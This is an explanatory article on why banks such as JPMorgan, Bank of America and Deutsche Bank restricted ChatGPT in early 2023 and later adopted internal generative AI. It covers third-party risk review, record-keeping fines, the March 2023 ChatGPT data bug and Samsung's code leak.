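# How banks and other heavily regulated firms restricted and then adopted generative AI, 2023 to 2024

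## Controls a regulated firm applies to new software

Generative AI is software that produces text, code or images in response to a request. The best-known early example is ChatGPT, a chatbot that the American company OpenAI released in November 2022. Within three months, several of the largest banks had barred or limited staff use of it. By the end of 2024, many of these banks ran generative AI on internal systems for tens of thousands of employees. Insurers, hospitals, law firms and government departments faced the same choice under their own rules.

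CNN (2023) reported on 22 February 2023 that JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, had restricted ChatGPT among its staff worldwide. CNN's single unnamed source said the decision followed from the bank's limits on third-party software and not from any particular problem. A Bloomberg story of the same day, carried by InvestmentNews as *JPMorgan reins in workers' use of ChatGPT* (2023), attributed the restriction to "normal controls around third-party software". By late July 2024 roughly 50,000 employees had access to LLM Suite, the bank's internal assistant, according to *JPMorgan's new AI chatbot could make the bank operate like the intelligence community* (Confino, 2024). People with knowledge of the plans told CNBC that the assistant's model at launch came from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT (*JPMorgan Chase is giving its employees an AI assistant*, on NBC DFW's site).

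Teresa Heitsenrether, JPMorgan's chief data and analytics officer, told CNBC in 2024 that the bank had not wanted to expose its data to outside providers or let them train models on it. Her explanation is more specific than the 2023 one but consistent with it, since one purpose of controls on outside software is to keep data inside the bank. However, the 2023 account rests on anonymous sources, and Heitsenrether was speaking from memory when she was already in charge of adoption. Both accounts point to controls that predated ChatGPT and were not specific to AI.

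### What makes a firm heavily regulated

A heavily regulated firm needs a licence to operate, and government examiners can read its internal files. The law requires it to keep certain information confidential and certain records complete, and its managers can face personal penalties. Most companies have one or two of these burdens, but a large bank has all of them.

In the United States, a bank needs a charter and federal deposit insurance. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) may by statute end that insurance if the bank engages in "unsafe or unsound practices" (quoted in an FDIC rule, Federal Register, 2026). Examiners have visitorial powers, meaning the right to inspect a bank and oversee its conduct. The Federal Reserve Board argued in *Role of Supervisory Guidance* (2021) that these powers let examiners raise concerns about conduct that does not violate the law.

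Confidentiality controls cover what customers tell the bank, while record-keeping controls cover business messages, among other records, which a bank's securities arm must store so that regulators can read them later. Finextra, a trade news site, noted in its report on the ChatGPT restriction that JPMorgan was among several banks that had just paid huge fines over employees' use of WhatsApp with clients, but it did not claim that the fines caused the restriction. A chatbot on an outside website raises a similar difficulty, because staff type business text into a channel that the firm does not record.

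Under the same statute, regulators can issue orders against "institution-affiliated parties", a term that includes directors, officers and employees, and can fine them. Someone who recklessly engages in an unsafe practice can be fined up to $25,000, before inflation adjustments, for each day it continues, if the practice is part of a pattern, causes more than a minimal loss or brings that person a gain. An honest misjudgement about a chatbot would fall well short of this standard, but a manager who approves a new tool signs a document that an examiner may read years later.

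### Rules, guidance and examination findings

A rule, or regulation, creates a legal duty, and a regulator can punish a firm for breaking it. Supervisory guidance is a regulator's published view of sound practice and creates no legal duty. In an examination finding, examiners tell a single firm what they think is wrong with its practices. The best-known kind in US banking is the "matter requiring attention", or MRA.

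In its 2021 rule, the Federal Reserve's board promised that its examiners would not criticise a bank for "violating" guidance, but they may criticise the underlying practice and refer to guidance for examples of a better one. A commenter who opposed the rule thought this a distinction that "human beings" would struggle to "parse in practice", and the objection has force. If a bank had no process for checking suppliers, examiners would criticise its supplier risk and cite the guidance as an illustration. For the bank, the result is much the same as if the guidance had been compulsory.

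Banks have little room to refuse supervisory findings. The Regulatory Transparency Project's *May I Offer You Some Guidance?* quotes a 2013 Federal Reserve letter that describes matters requiring attention (MRAs) as issues that "must be addressed". Findings can also count against a bank when it applies to expand. One commenter on the 2021 rule asked the board to stop using the policy that allows this, and the board replied only that it judges each application on its merits. The board also declined to treat the examples in guidance as a safe harbour, so a bank that follows them may still face criticism.

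Banks' trade groups petitioned in 2018 for MRAs to rest only on violations of law or demonstrably unsafe practices. The board refused, saying that examiners should catch weak practices early. The complaint that guidance is optional in law but compulsory in practice extends well beyond banking. Parrillo's *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind* examines it across federal agencies, drawing on interviews with 135 people.

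Since 2 November 2026 the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, may issue a matter requiring attention (MRA) only on the narrower grounds set out in the OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026). The bank must have broken a banking law, or an imprudent practice must have materially harmed its finances or reasonably be expected to harm them or the deposit insurance fund. Examiners can raise lesser concerns as "supervisory observations", and the bank decides what to do about them. The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026). In 2023 no such test applied, and an examiner could raise an MRA over a gap in a bank's software controls before it had caused any financial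 loss.

### Three lines of defence

Large banks divide risk control among three groups, known in the industry as the three lines of defence. The OCC's *Appendix D to Part 30* (2023) names them as front line units, independent risk management and internal audit. For new software, the first line is the business team that wants it and the technology staff who will run it, and they are responsible for the risk. The second line consists of risk and compliance specialists who report separately from the business, set limits on what the business may do and can refuse a proposal. Internal audit, the third line, checks afterwards whether the other two followed the bank's policies. It reports to the board of directors and has no role in approval.

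The OCC began conveying these "heightened expectations" to large banks informally, through its supervisors, in 2010 but did not adopt them as formal guidelines until 2014. The guidelines have a firmer legal basis than ordinary guidance because Congress expressly authorised the agencies to set safety standards by "regulation or guideline".

The separation matters for a tool like ChatGPT because the people who would gain from it cannot approve it alone. A head of trading can argue for it, but someone with no stake in trading's results has to agree.

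### The path of one ordinary application

Suppose a lending team wants a young company's web service that reads scanned loan agreements, including clients' names and terms, and copies the dates and amounts into a spreadsheet. Banks name and order the review steps differently, and regulators let them decide who can reject a purchase at each step, so the reviewers described below are typical but not required. The main US text on the subject, the Federal Register's *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships* (2023), came out that June, four months after JPMorgan's restriction, and replaced guidance that each agency had issued separately.

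The team's manager first submits a request explaining what the service is for, what it will cost, which customer information it will handle and what the bank would do if the supplier stopped operating. The bank uses these answers to assign a risk level, which determines how thorough the later checks will be. The head of the lending unit can stop the request at this stage by declining to sponsor it, and the technology department can stop it if the bank already owns something that does the job.

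Next, specialists in third-party risk management examine the supplier. They look at its owners, finances, experience, insurance and subcontractors, and at independent auditors' reports on its controls. Young companies often do badly because they have a short history and may not share what a bank asks for. When a bank can't get the information it needs, the agencies advise it to record what is missing, and then to find other evidence, add its own controls or consider another supplier. A bank that knows a supplier well from one activity should still examine it for the next. The specialists can stop the application by withholding clearance.

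A security team then asks where the loan files will go, who can open them and how the supplier protects them. It may want to see encryption, multi-factor authentication and the results of penetration tests, in which hired attackers try to break in. If the answers are poor, the chief information security officer can refuse to connect the service to the bank's systems.

Lawyers review the contract, which provides much of the bank's protection. The Federal Register text describes terms that forbid the supplier to use or disclose the bank's information except to provide the service, and that require prompt notice of a security breach. Other terms let the bank audit the supplier and have its data returned or destroyed when the contract ends. For some relationships, the contract should also state that the bank's regulators may examine the supplier's work. Suppliers usually offer a standard contract,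 and a bank may lack the bargaining power to change it. In that case, the agencies advise the bank to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable and, if it is not, to consider other suppliers or do the work in-house. Lawyers can hold up the application until the terms are acceptable.

An executive or a committee decides whether to approve the software and, if so, accepts the remaining risk on the bank's behalf. The board of directors may approve plans for critical activities, though a tool that reads loan documents would be unlikely to need that. The approver can reject the software or approve it with conditions, such as a trial with one team.

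Once the service is in use, the bank monitors it by reading performance reports, meeting the supplier and testing its own controls. Staff report security breaches and repeated failures to senior management, which can suspend the service. Internal auditors may find that someone skipped a step. A regulator can also direct the bank to end the relationship, and the agencies suggest a contract term that lets the bank do so without penalty.

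At least five groups can therefore stop the loan reader, and only its sponsor has a strong reason to push for approval. Reviewers who block a useful tool are seldom held responsible for the hours it would have saved. However, the agencies tell banks to match the effort to the risk, and a bank that does so can approve a harmless tool quickly. The agencies now accept that their 2023 guidance has discouraged banks from using newer suppliers, or at least that banks have read it that way, according to Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). In September 2026 they proposed a replacement with fewer lists of factors and more deference to a bank's "reasonable judgment". The comment period runs until 16 December, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026),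 so the 2023 guidance still applies.

ChatGPT went through none of these steps. Anyone with a browser could open it, so it had no sponsor, no risk level and no contract beyond the standard consumer terms. Because ordinary controls bar staff from using unapproved software for work, a bank could restrict ChatGPT without having an opinion about AI.

### What a large language model does

Putting ChatGPT through this process would not have settled the matter quickly either, because of how it works. ChatGPT is an interface to a large language model, a program that continues text. Its developer trains the model on an enormous body of writing. The model predicts the next word or piece of a word, and a training procedure compares the prediction with the actual text and adjusts billions of internal numbers to make the right prediction slightly more likely. Further training teaches the model to follow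 a question with an answer. When a user types a request, the model computes a probability for each possible next piece, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete.

In early 2023 ChatGPT ran on OpenAI's servers, so an employee who asked it to shorten a memo about a client had to send the memo outside the bank. In *A major bank has banned ChatGPT* (Estrada, 2023), Michael Schrage, a research fellow at the MIT Sloan School, said that overly detailed requests might reveal things that a bank or its clients would rather not share. Schrage was not certain how OpenAI handled the requests it received, and a bank's security reviewer would have been no more certain without a contract.

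Answers can also be false. The procedure favors likely continuations, and no step in it checks a finished sentence against a reliable source, so a model can present an invented figure in the same confident prose as a correct one. In a passage quoted by Futurism, Morgan Stanley warned of this problem, known as hallucination, in tasks that need high accuracy. The concern remained after the restrictions ended. Heitsenrether told CNBC in 2024 that JPMorgan was more cautious about using generative AI to deal directly with customers, because a chatbot might give them bad information.

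The same question can also get different answers, because the software usually picks the next piece of text partly by chance. For example, after writing "the main risk in this contract is", a model might give "default" a probability of 60%, "currency" 30% and "delay" 10%. If the software picks according to those probabilities, the chance that two runs produce the same word is 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1², or 46%. When the words differ, the rest of each answer builds on a different beginning. Setting the software to always take the likeliest piece removes most of this variation, but users couldn't do that on ChatGPT's public site.

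The vendor could also change the model. Vikram Bhargava, who teaches at the George Washington University School of Business, told Estrada that what was true of ChatGPT then "might not be true in three months". Such changes undermine the usual acceptance test for software. A tester can run the loan reader on a hundred agreements with known contents, count the errors and expect the same result the next day. The same test on a chatbot gives an estimate of how often it errs, for one version and on questions like those in the test. Banks already used model risk management for software whose output is an estimate, but they had built it largely around credit scores and trading models. Regulators replaced the guidance behind it in April 2026, according to the FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026).

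## How banks blocked ChatGPT in early 2023

JPMorgan's restriction became public on Wednesday 22 February 2023. By Friday the press had reported similar measures at Bank of America, Citigroup, Deutsche Bank, Goldman Sachs and Wells Fargo. The measures varied, though headlines described them as bans. Some banks had blocked ChatGPT, so the site no longer opened on their equipment, while others had restricted it by policy, which forbids or limits use whether or not the site still opens. According to a list Fortune compiled later in 2023, *Apple, Goldman Sachs, and Samsung among growing list of companies banning employees*, at least five of the six banks went further than Amazon, which only warned staff to keep confidential information out of the chatbot.

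### Six banks in three days

JPMorgan restricted employees' use of ChatGPT and may have blocked it. Everything known about the measure at the time came from unnamed people. Business Insider's *Goldman Sachs and Citi are reportedly restricting employees' use of ChatGPT* (2023) summarized the first report, from the Telegraph, which said the bank had limited use among traders because it feared regulators might act if sensitive financial information reached the chatbot. Bloomberg and CNN instead described a firm-wide measure that resulted from ordinary software controls rather than any incident. The Wall Street Journal's *JPMorgan Restricts Employees From Using ChatGPT* (2023) reported that the number of employees who had been using the chatbot was unknown. CBS News' *JPMorgan Chase bars employees from using ChatGPT* confirmed the restriction with its own source, but the bank declined to comment.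 The bank also did not answer Fortune's question about how the restriction worked.

Bank of America told employees that ChatGPT and OpenAI were "prohibited from business use", according to people with knowledge of the matter cited in Bloomberg Law's *Wall Street Banks Are Cracking Down on AI-Powered ChatGPT* (2023). The bank had added ChatGPT to a routine reminder that already listed WhatsApp among unauthorized apps. In internal meetings, managers also told staff that new technology needed a review before anyone used it in business communications, according to Retail Banker International's summary of the reports. It is unclear whether the bank also blocked the site on its computers.

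Citigroup blocked ChatGPT. In February the only source for this was one unnamed person, and the bank declined to comment. A spokesperson later told Fortune that Citigroup was "actively exploring" ways to understand the technology's benefits and risks. Fortune wrote that the bank had added ChatGPT to its standard controls, which automatically restrict certain categories of websites.

Goldman Sachs also used an automatic restriction on third-party software, again according to an unnamed source. The bank did not comment. How many people the restriction covered is unclear. Business Insider referred to employees in its headline but to traders in its summary of Bloomberg's report, and Fortune referred to employees in general.

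Deutsche Bank's block is the best sourced, because a spokesperson confirmed and explained it. The bank had disabled staff access to ChatGPT, which the spokesperson called standard practice for third-party websites. The spokesperson said the bank was trying to prevent data leakage and was not judging how useful the tool was.

A Wells Fargo spokesperson said "we are imposing usage limits on ChatGPT" while the bank evaluated safe ways to use such technology, according to ZeroHedge's *Wave Of Wall Street Banks Join JPMorgan In ChatGPT Crackdown* (2023), which repackaged that week's reports. The spokesperson did not explain the limits, so they may have been mild, but Bloomberg Law counted Wells Fargo among the lenders that had "banned" the tool.

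The dates show when reporters learned of each measure, which may be later than when the bank took it. Fortune could date Deutsche Bank's block only to "at least February". An automatic filter at Citigroup or Goldman Sachs might have been blocking staff for weeks before anyone told a journalist, so the order of the stories is poor evidence that the banks copied one another. All six measures came before Samsung engineers leaked confidential code to ChatGPT, an incident that became public in April. The leak therefore played no part in the banks' decisions, though it later became the standard argument for banning the chatbot.

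### How a bank can block a tool it has not judged

Web traffic from a bank's computers usually passes through filtering software, which checks the address of each page an employee requests. The software's supplier typically sorts websites into categories such as gambling, personal email, file storage and social media, and the bank chooses whether to allow or block each category. An employee who requests a blocked site sees a refusal notice. The bank can set a separate rule for sites too new to have a category, and a cautious bank blocks them. An employee who needs a blocked site must ask for an exception and give a business reason.

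These filters covered ordinary websites. Most banks still barred staff from opening Facebook or Instagram in the office or on company devices, according to a Financial News passage quoted by ZeroHedge. ChatGPT was new, belonged to an outside company, and let anyone paste text into it, so a rule written years earlier for file-sharing sites or web email would block it for the same reasons.

Calling the block "automatic" probably overstates the case, though. ChatGPT had been open to the public for almost three months by late February, and Fortune reported that Citigroup "added" it to the controls. Someone at the bank or at the filter's supplier most likely had to notice the site and categorize it. But that person only had to check whether ChatGPT was an unapproved outside service that could receive the bank's text. It plainly was, regardless of how good the model was.

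Lists of unapproved apps matter most for tools that staff can reach on their own phones, where the bank's filter has no effect. Policies usually allow business messages only on approved channels, which rules out even apps that do not exist yet. The list names the apps that staff are most likely to use anyway. Bank of America's existing policy may therefore have ruled out ChatGPT for much of its business before the February reminder, but once the reminder named it, staff could no longer say that nobody had mentioned it. Compliance staff repeat the list in reminders and can add a name in a few minutes, without a project or budget. Many firms also ask employees to confirm in writing that they have complied, as Bank of America's securities units did every year.

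Several of these banks were investing heavily in AI at the time. Two days after JPMorgan's restriction, Estrada noted that the bank had recently come first in an index of AI maturity at 23 large North American and European banks, compiled by the data company Evident. In its annual report for 2022, JPMorgan wrote of "imagining new ways" to help employees with large language models, and it named ChatGPT as an example. Goldman Sachs had trial projects for classifying documents and summarizing companies' earnings calls. Deutsche Bank was developing its own chatbots and was an early partner for Google Cloud's generative AI. Announcements like these are easy to make and do not prove that every executive was enthusiastic, but they suggest that the banks were not rejecting the technology itself when they blocked ChatGPT.

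Banks also lost little by keeping the block in place in early 2023. A Bloomberg report carried by ThinkAdvisor (2023) described how people in finance had been using ChatGPT. An oil trader had it write a research note that read well but contained outdated information she had to correct. A bond trader in mainland China saved time on routine policy reports but spent part of it checking facts. A credit analyst told a colleague to stop drafting earnings reports with it because the drafts were so bad. None of the six banks publicly gave accuracy as its reason for the block, but these faults left little pressure to make exceptions.

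Few firms outside finance had gone so far. In a poll of human resources leaders by the consulting firm Gartner, only 3% said they had banned ChatGPT for all business purposes, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Nearly Half of Firms Are Drafting Policies on ChatGPT Use*. Almost half were writing guidance, and a third had no plans to issue any. Default controls may explain much of the difference between banks and other firms, because a bank with strict filters had to decide to allow ChatGPT, while staff at an ordinary company could use it unless the company acted to block it.

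### The duty to keep messages, and the fines

Reports on the bans often mentioned the WhatsApp fines, which arose from a record-keeping duty on broker-dealers. These firms trade securities for customers or for themselves, and large banks own several of them. Rule 17a-4(b)(4) under the Securities Exchange Act requires a broker-dealer to keep the originals of all messages it receives about its business, and copies of all those it sends, for at least three years. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regards these records as its main means of checking that firms obey securities laws, including those against fraud. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) imposes similar duties on banks' derivatives businesses, covering spoken and written exchanges that lead to a trade.

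Off-channel communications are business messages sent through apps that the firm does not record. In September 2021, SEC staff began checking whether broker-dealers were preserving business messages on employees' personal phones. They asked Bank of America for data from about 30 people and found that nearly all had sent or received business messages off-channel, tens of thousands in total, according to the order against the bank's securities units (SEC, 2022). The bank's policy already forbade this. The bank monitored and archived messages on approved channels but did too little to check that people used them, and dozens of the senior staff responsible for enforcing the policy had broken it themselves.

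According to the CFTC's *In the Matter of Bank of America, N.A.*, the head of one of Bank of America's trading desks told traders to delete messages from their phones. In March 2021 he had them use the encrypted app Signal and set their group's messages to disappear after a day. The group sent about 250 more messages after CFTC staff raised the matter with the bank that May. The bank neither admitted nor denied these findings, though it admitted the wider failure to keep records.

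JPMorgan settled first, on 17 December 2021. The SEC announced its penalty in *JPMorgan Admits to Widespread Recordkeeping Failures and Agrees to Pay $125 Million* (2021), and the CFTC (2021) announced its own. Eleven more financial groups settled on 27 September 2022, and the SEC (2022) and the CFTC (2022) each listed the penalties. Wells Fargo settled with both agencies on 8 August 2023. The CFTC (2023) announced its penalty, and InvestmentNews' *Fines for Wall Street communications violations reach $2.5B* (2023) reported the SEC's. The table gives the penalties for the six banks and for Morgan Stanley.

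| Bank | Date of settlement | SEC penalty | CFTC penalty | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JPMorgan | 17 December 2021 | $125 million | $75 million | $200 million |
| Bank of America | 27 September 2022 | $125 million | $100 million | $225 million |
| Citigroup | 27 September 2022 | $125 million | $75 million | $200 million |
| Deutsche Bank | 27 September 2022 | $125 million | $75 million | $200 million |
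| Goldman Sachs | 27 September 2022 | $125 million | $75 million | $200 million |
| Morgan Stanley | 27 September 2022 | $125 million | $75 million | $200 million |
| Wells Fargo | 8 August 2023 | $125 million | $75 million | $200 million |

Bank of America paid $225 million in fines for failing to monitor messaging apps. Fortune's entry on the bank said regulators had levied "over $2 billion in fines for the firm's failure" to do so, which a reader could easily take to mean that one bank paid the whole sum. The $2 billion is the total for the twelve financial groups that settled in 2021 and 2022: $1,110 million to the SEC and $711 million to the CFTC in September 2022, plus JPMorgan's $200 million, for a total of $2,021 million. InvestmentNews correctly reported in February 2023 that the fines of more than $2 billion were spread over a dozen banks.

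The SEC's order also automatically disqualified Bank of America's securities units from using certain exemptions for securities offerings, but the SEC granted them a waiver the same day, according to a notice from FINRA (2024), the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body. The bank also had to hire an outside compliance consultant within 30 days. The consultant had 90 days from the date of the engagement letter to complete a review, which had to cover the bank's measures for preventing "the use of unauthorized communications methods". On that timetable, the review would have ended in January or February 2023, with a written report due up to 45 days later. When Bank of America added ChatGPT to the list, it was probably awaiting the consultant's report on how it controlled unapproved apps, or had just received it.

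### Citadel and Morgan Stanley

While some banks were blocking ChatGPT, two large financial firms were trying to license it. Ken Griffin, the founder of the hedge fund Citadel and the trading firm Citadel Securities, told Bloomberg in March 2023 that his firms were negotiating a company-wide licence. He expected ChatGPT to help developers write code, translate software from one programming language to another and analyze information. BNN Bloomberg wrote that month that Citadel had "embraced" the chatbot, which was premature because the firm was still negotiating. Doherty and Marques, in *Citadel Negotiating Enterprise-Wide ChatGPT License, Griffin Says*, noted that questions remained about how either firm would use the tool. Fortune (2023) still described the talks as under way on 7 June, and their outcome is uncertain.

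Citadel is not a bank and had not paid an off-channel fine, but it did face an SEC investigation over WhatsApp. By September 2023 the hedge fund was preparing to fight the investigation in court if necessary, according to people cited in Bloomberg Law's *Citadel Ready to Spar With Gensler’s SEC Over WhatsApp Probe* (2023). Griffin may have been more willing than the head of a large bank to get into a dispute with regulators. But a negotiated licence is also more cautious than it sounds, because it gives the firm a contract with the supplier, which the firm does not have when staff use the public site.

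Morgan Stanley's case is better documented. On 14 March 2023, the day OpenAI released GPT-4, Morgan Stanley (2023) announced that its wealth management division was building an internal service on the model. The service would answer financial advisers' questions using only the bank's own research and other material, with links to the source documents. Prakash (2023) reported in *Morgan Stanley is testing OpenAI's chatbot that sometimes 'hallucinates'* that the bank was already testing the service with 300 advisers and planned to extend it to all 16,000. Jeff McMillan, the division's head of analytics and data, told Prakash that it was "no small feat" to fit such technology into a regulated business with proper controls.

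Prakash called this the first known use of ChatGPT in banking, but Morgan Stanley stated in its announcement that its systems "do not use ChatGPT" and that it was using GPT-4 with its own content and controls. The distinction mattered because ChatGPT was a public website under consumer terms, while GPT-4 was a model that a bank could obtain under a contract and place behind its own software. A bank could therefore consistently refuse the website and buy the model in the same month.

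### How far the fines explain the bans

The evidence linking Bank of America's restriction of ChatGPT to the record-keeping fines is strong but circumstantial. The bank had paid the largest fine of the six, and a consultant had been examining its controls on unapproved apps. It put ChatGPT on the same list as WhatsApp, treating it as another unrecorded channel. Managers spoke of reviewing technology before its use in business communications, which echoed the wording of the record-keeping cases. No one at the bank has publicly said that the fines were the reason.

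The evidence that record-keeping fines led to the restrictions is weaker at other banks. Deutsche Bank's spokesperson gave data leakage as the reason. The sources on Citigroup and Goldman Sachs described filters for outside software, which would have worked the same way without the fines. The Telegraph's report on JPMorgan mentioned regulators, but the concern it described was disclosing sensitive information, not failing to keep a copy. InvestmentNews mentioned the fines in its story on JPMorgan, but only as a reason why caution was understandable at closely regulated lenders.

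Wells Fargo limited ChatGPT in February 2023, almost six months before it paid any fine, so the fine itself can't have prompted the restriction, though fear of one could have. Bank of America settled 16 months after the CFTC first warned it in May 2021, so Wells Fargo may well have known by February 2023 that it was in trouble with regulators. Newspapers had also reported the other banks' penalties.

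Morgan Stanley paid the same $200 million in fines as Citigroup, Deutsche Bank and Goldman Sachs, on the same day, and less than six months later it announced a system built on OpenAI's newest model. This makes it harder to argue that the fines turned banks against generative AI. The fines gave banks a reason to avoid channels they could not record, but not a model whose inputs and outputs they could store.

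The WhatsApp fines were for messages between people, such as colleagues, clients and brokers, and the orders did not address whether a question typed into a chatbot was also a communication that the firm had to keep. Compliance officers could restrict chatbots without settling this. Their employers had just paid hundreds of millions of dollars over unrecorded messages, and none of them would have wanted to be the test case for unrecorded chatbot prompts.

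Ordinary software controls would probably have led to most of the bans even without the WhatsApp fines, but the fines probably made compliance departments quicker to act and less willing to grant exceptions. Verizon, a telephone company with no history of such fines, barred ChatGPT from its systems the week before JPMorgan's restriction became public, out of concern for customer data and source code.

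The blocks were also a poor remedy for the problem behind the fines, because the off-channel cases concerned messages on personal phones, which a filter on the bank's network does not reach. ThinkAdvisor reported that one salesperson at a US bank had already used ChatGPT on his own device to get an overview of a client. He said it was faster than searching the web, but he had to check the result and could not put it in an internal report.

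## Data leaks through chatbots, and use that continued despite bans

Deutsche Bank blocked ChatGPT to prevent data leakage, and fear of leaks soon became a common reason for restricting chatbots. "Leak" can refer to several events. The vendor may store what an employee types, and its staff may read it. A software fault may show the text to a stranger. The vendor may train a model on the text, and the model may later repeat it to another user. Some of these events are routine, but there is little or no public evidence that others have happened.

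### What can happen to text typed into a chatbot

In early 2023 ChatGPT saved users' conversations by default, as Jo noted in *Samsung bans AI chatbots after leak* (2023). A bank employee who pasted in a memo about a client therefore left a copy with OpenAI.

The vendor's staff may be able to read stored text. OpenAI could search it, since the company used a program to examine its message logs after a fault in March 2023, according to OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage*. Press reports on the best-known leak, at Samsung, do not suggest that anyone at OpenAI read Samsung's text, but an employer had no way to check whether the vendor's staff had read its data.

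OpenAI said it could train on what users typed into ChatGPT and asked them not to "share any sensitive information", as Gordon reported in *Samsung threatens to fire employees if they leak data to A.I. chatbots* (2023). In late April 2023, OpenAI announced a setting that kept a user's chats out of training and said it would exclude business subscribers' chats automatically. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI trained on a particular company's text before then.

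A chatbot can repeat one user's secret to another because of training only if the vendor includes the text in a training run, the model retains the actual words, and someone types a request that draws them out. The model changes only when its developer trains a new version, so a secret could not reach a competitor the next day by this route. Jo wrote that ChatGPT used stored inputs to answer other users' questions, which wrongly suggests that the chatbot looked through old conversations. The concern is still reasonable, because models sometimes repeat passages from their training text, especially ones that appeared many times. But no one has shown that this happened with Samsung's code.

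### The ChatGPT fault of March 2023

On 20 March 2023, about a month after the banks' restrictions became public, OpenAI took ChatGPT offline because some users could see titles from other people's chat histories. The first message of a new conversation may also have been visible in another user's history if both people were active at about the same time. Most titles would reveal little, but the title of a chat about an unannounced merger could move a share price.

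The cause was an ordinary programming error in redis-py, an open-source library. OpenAI kept user information in a cache, a fast temporary store, so that its servers did not have to query the main database for every request. The servers shared a pool of connections to the cache. On each connection, requests went into one queue and responses came out of another, and the software matched them by order. If a server cancelled a request after sending it but before collecting the response, that response stayed in the queue, and the next request on the connection could receive it.

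Usually the leftover data was the wrong type, and the user saw an error message. Occasionally it was the type the server expected, and the server passed one person's information to another. At 1 a.m. Pacific time that Monday, OpenAI made a change that caused a spike in cancelled requests, and both problems became more common.

The fault may also have exposed the payment details of what OpenAI said were 1.2% of the subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the paid version, who were active during a nine-hour window. Another user could have seen their name, email address, payment address, card type, expiry date and the last four digits of their card number. OpenAI believed that very few people's details had reached another user, because a subscriber would have had to open a misdirected email or visit a particular account page during those hours. It did not say how many users' chat titles were exposed.

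OpenAI had an interest in making the incident look small, and no outside investigator has published a count to check against its own. However, OpenAI explained the incident in detail and admitted a failure that customers would hold against it. The fault was unrelated to how language models work and could have occurred in an email service. A promise not to train on customers' text would not have protected them from it.

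### Samsung

The best-known leak happened at Samsung Electronics. Samsung had allowed its engineers to use ChatGPT to help fix source code, according to Kim (2023), in *Spooked by data leak, Samsung bans use of ChatGPT, other AI tools*. The semiconductor division then found three cases in which engineers had entered sensitive information. In early April 2023, Korean media reported that one employee had uploaded confidential source code while asking for help with a faulty database, and that another had shared the contents of an entire meeting to get minutes written.

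Samsung had permitted its engineers to use the chatbot on source code, although people often cite the case as a warning about disobedient staff. The engineers seem to have misjudged what they could safely paste into it. The case is better evidence against allowing chatbots without technical limits than about whether bans work.

Reports differ on how the semiconductor division responded. Jo wrote that the company immediately told the division's staff not to use generative AI for work, while company officials told Kim that the division had sharply curtailed its use without banning it. Samsung's formal ban applied to a different division, which makes phones and appliances. In a memo dated 28 April, the company told staff there that it was temporarily banning generative AI tools on company computers, tablets and phones. The ban took effect on 1 May and covered ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Microsoft's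 Bing chatbot.

Staff could still use chatbots on their own devices, but Samsung asked them not to enter anything about the company, themselves or their colleagues. It warned that breaking the security rules could lead to dismissal. The memo described the ban as temporary, until Samsung had a secure way to use the technology. The company said it was developing its own tools for translation, summaries and programming. SK Hynix, another Korean chipmaker, and the steelmaker Posco had also prohibited chatbots at work.

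Samsung surveyed staff in its phone and appliance division in April, and 65% of respondents thought that using ChatGPT for work could create security risks. They probably formed this opinion after the leaks had been in the news. The figure does not measure how many employees had pasted confidential text into a chatbot.

The code reached OpenAI, whose terms at the time allowed the company to train on it. Jo reported that it was "unclear" whether the information had reached other users. No published evidence shows that anyone else, including a competitor, obtained the code or that ChatGPT repeated it.

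The code and the meeting were Samsung's own, so the company could decide how much the loss mattered and what to do about it. A bank has less freedom, because much of what its employees might paste into a chatbot belongs to customers, and the bank has legal duties to protect it.

### How much confidential text staff pasted

The most widely quoted measurements come from Cyberhaven, which sells software that tracks and blocks the movement of confidential data. The software records what employees at client companies try to paste into websites, which is more reliable than surveying them. But its clients were worried enough about leaks to buy the software, and alarming figures help Cyberhaven sell more of it.

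Security Affairs and Dark Reading's *Employees Are Feeding Sensitive Biz Data to ChatGPT, Raising Security Fears* reported the 2023 results, and the law firm Davis Polk cited another figure from the same research in a client memo. Cyberhaven published later figures in *Surge in 'Shadow AI' Accounts Poses Fresh Risks to Corporate Data* (2024) and *Sensitive Enterprise Data Is Flowing Into AI Tools at Scale* (2026).

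| Period | What Cyberhaven counted | Result | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early 2023 | Knowledge workers who had tried ChatGPT at work | 5.6% | Security Affairs |
| Early 2023 | Employees who had put confidential company data into ChatGPT | 2.3% | Security Affairs |
| 1 March 2023 | Attempts to paste company data into ChatGPT, per 100,000 employees | 3,381 | Security Affairs |
| 2023 | Workers, out of 1.6 million, whose risky requests to ChatGPT the software detected and blocked | 4.2% | Dark Reading |
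| 2023 | Share of the data pasted into ChatGPT that was confidential | 11% | Davis Polk |
| March 2024 | Technology workers who put company data into an AI tool | 23.6% | Cyberhaven |
| March 2024 | Employees of financial firms who put company data into an AI tool | 4.7% | Cyberhaven |
| 2026 report | Share of interactions with AI tools that involved sensitive data | 39.7% | Cyberhaven |

As of 2023, only 2.3% of employees had ever entered confidential data into a chatbot, although such data made up 11% of what employees pasted. Even that small share of employees could produce many incidents in a large workforce. There were 3,381 attempts per 100,000 employees on 1 March, and if 11% of them involved confidential data, that would be about 370 per 100,000 employees in one day. This is a rough estimate, because the two figures may cover different dates and one person can paste many times.

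The 4.2% figure counts workers whose attempts the software blocked, so the data in those requests should not have reached OpenAI. Cyberhaven's examples still show what employees wanted to do. An executive pasted the company's 2023 strategy document into ChatGPT and asked for a slide presentation, and a doctor entered a patient's name and condition to get a letter to an insurer. Both were ordinary office tasks that the chatbot could probably do well.

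SC Media reported on an analysis of more than 3 million workers, which found that the amount of company data they put into AI tools rose by 485% between March 2023 and March 2024. The total presumably includes data that employers allowed staff to enter, so the increase reflects growth in AI use at least as much as growth in leaks.

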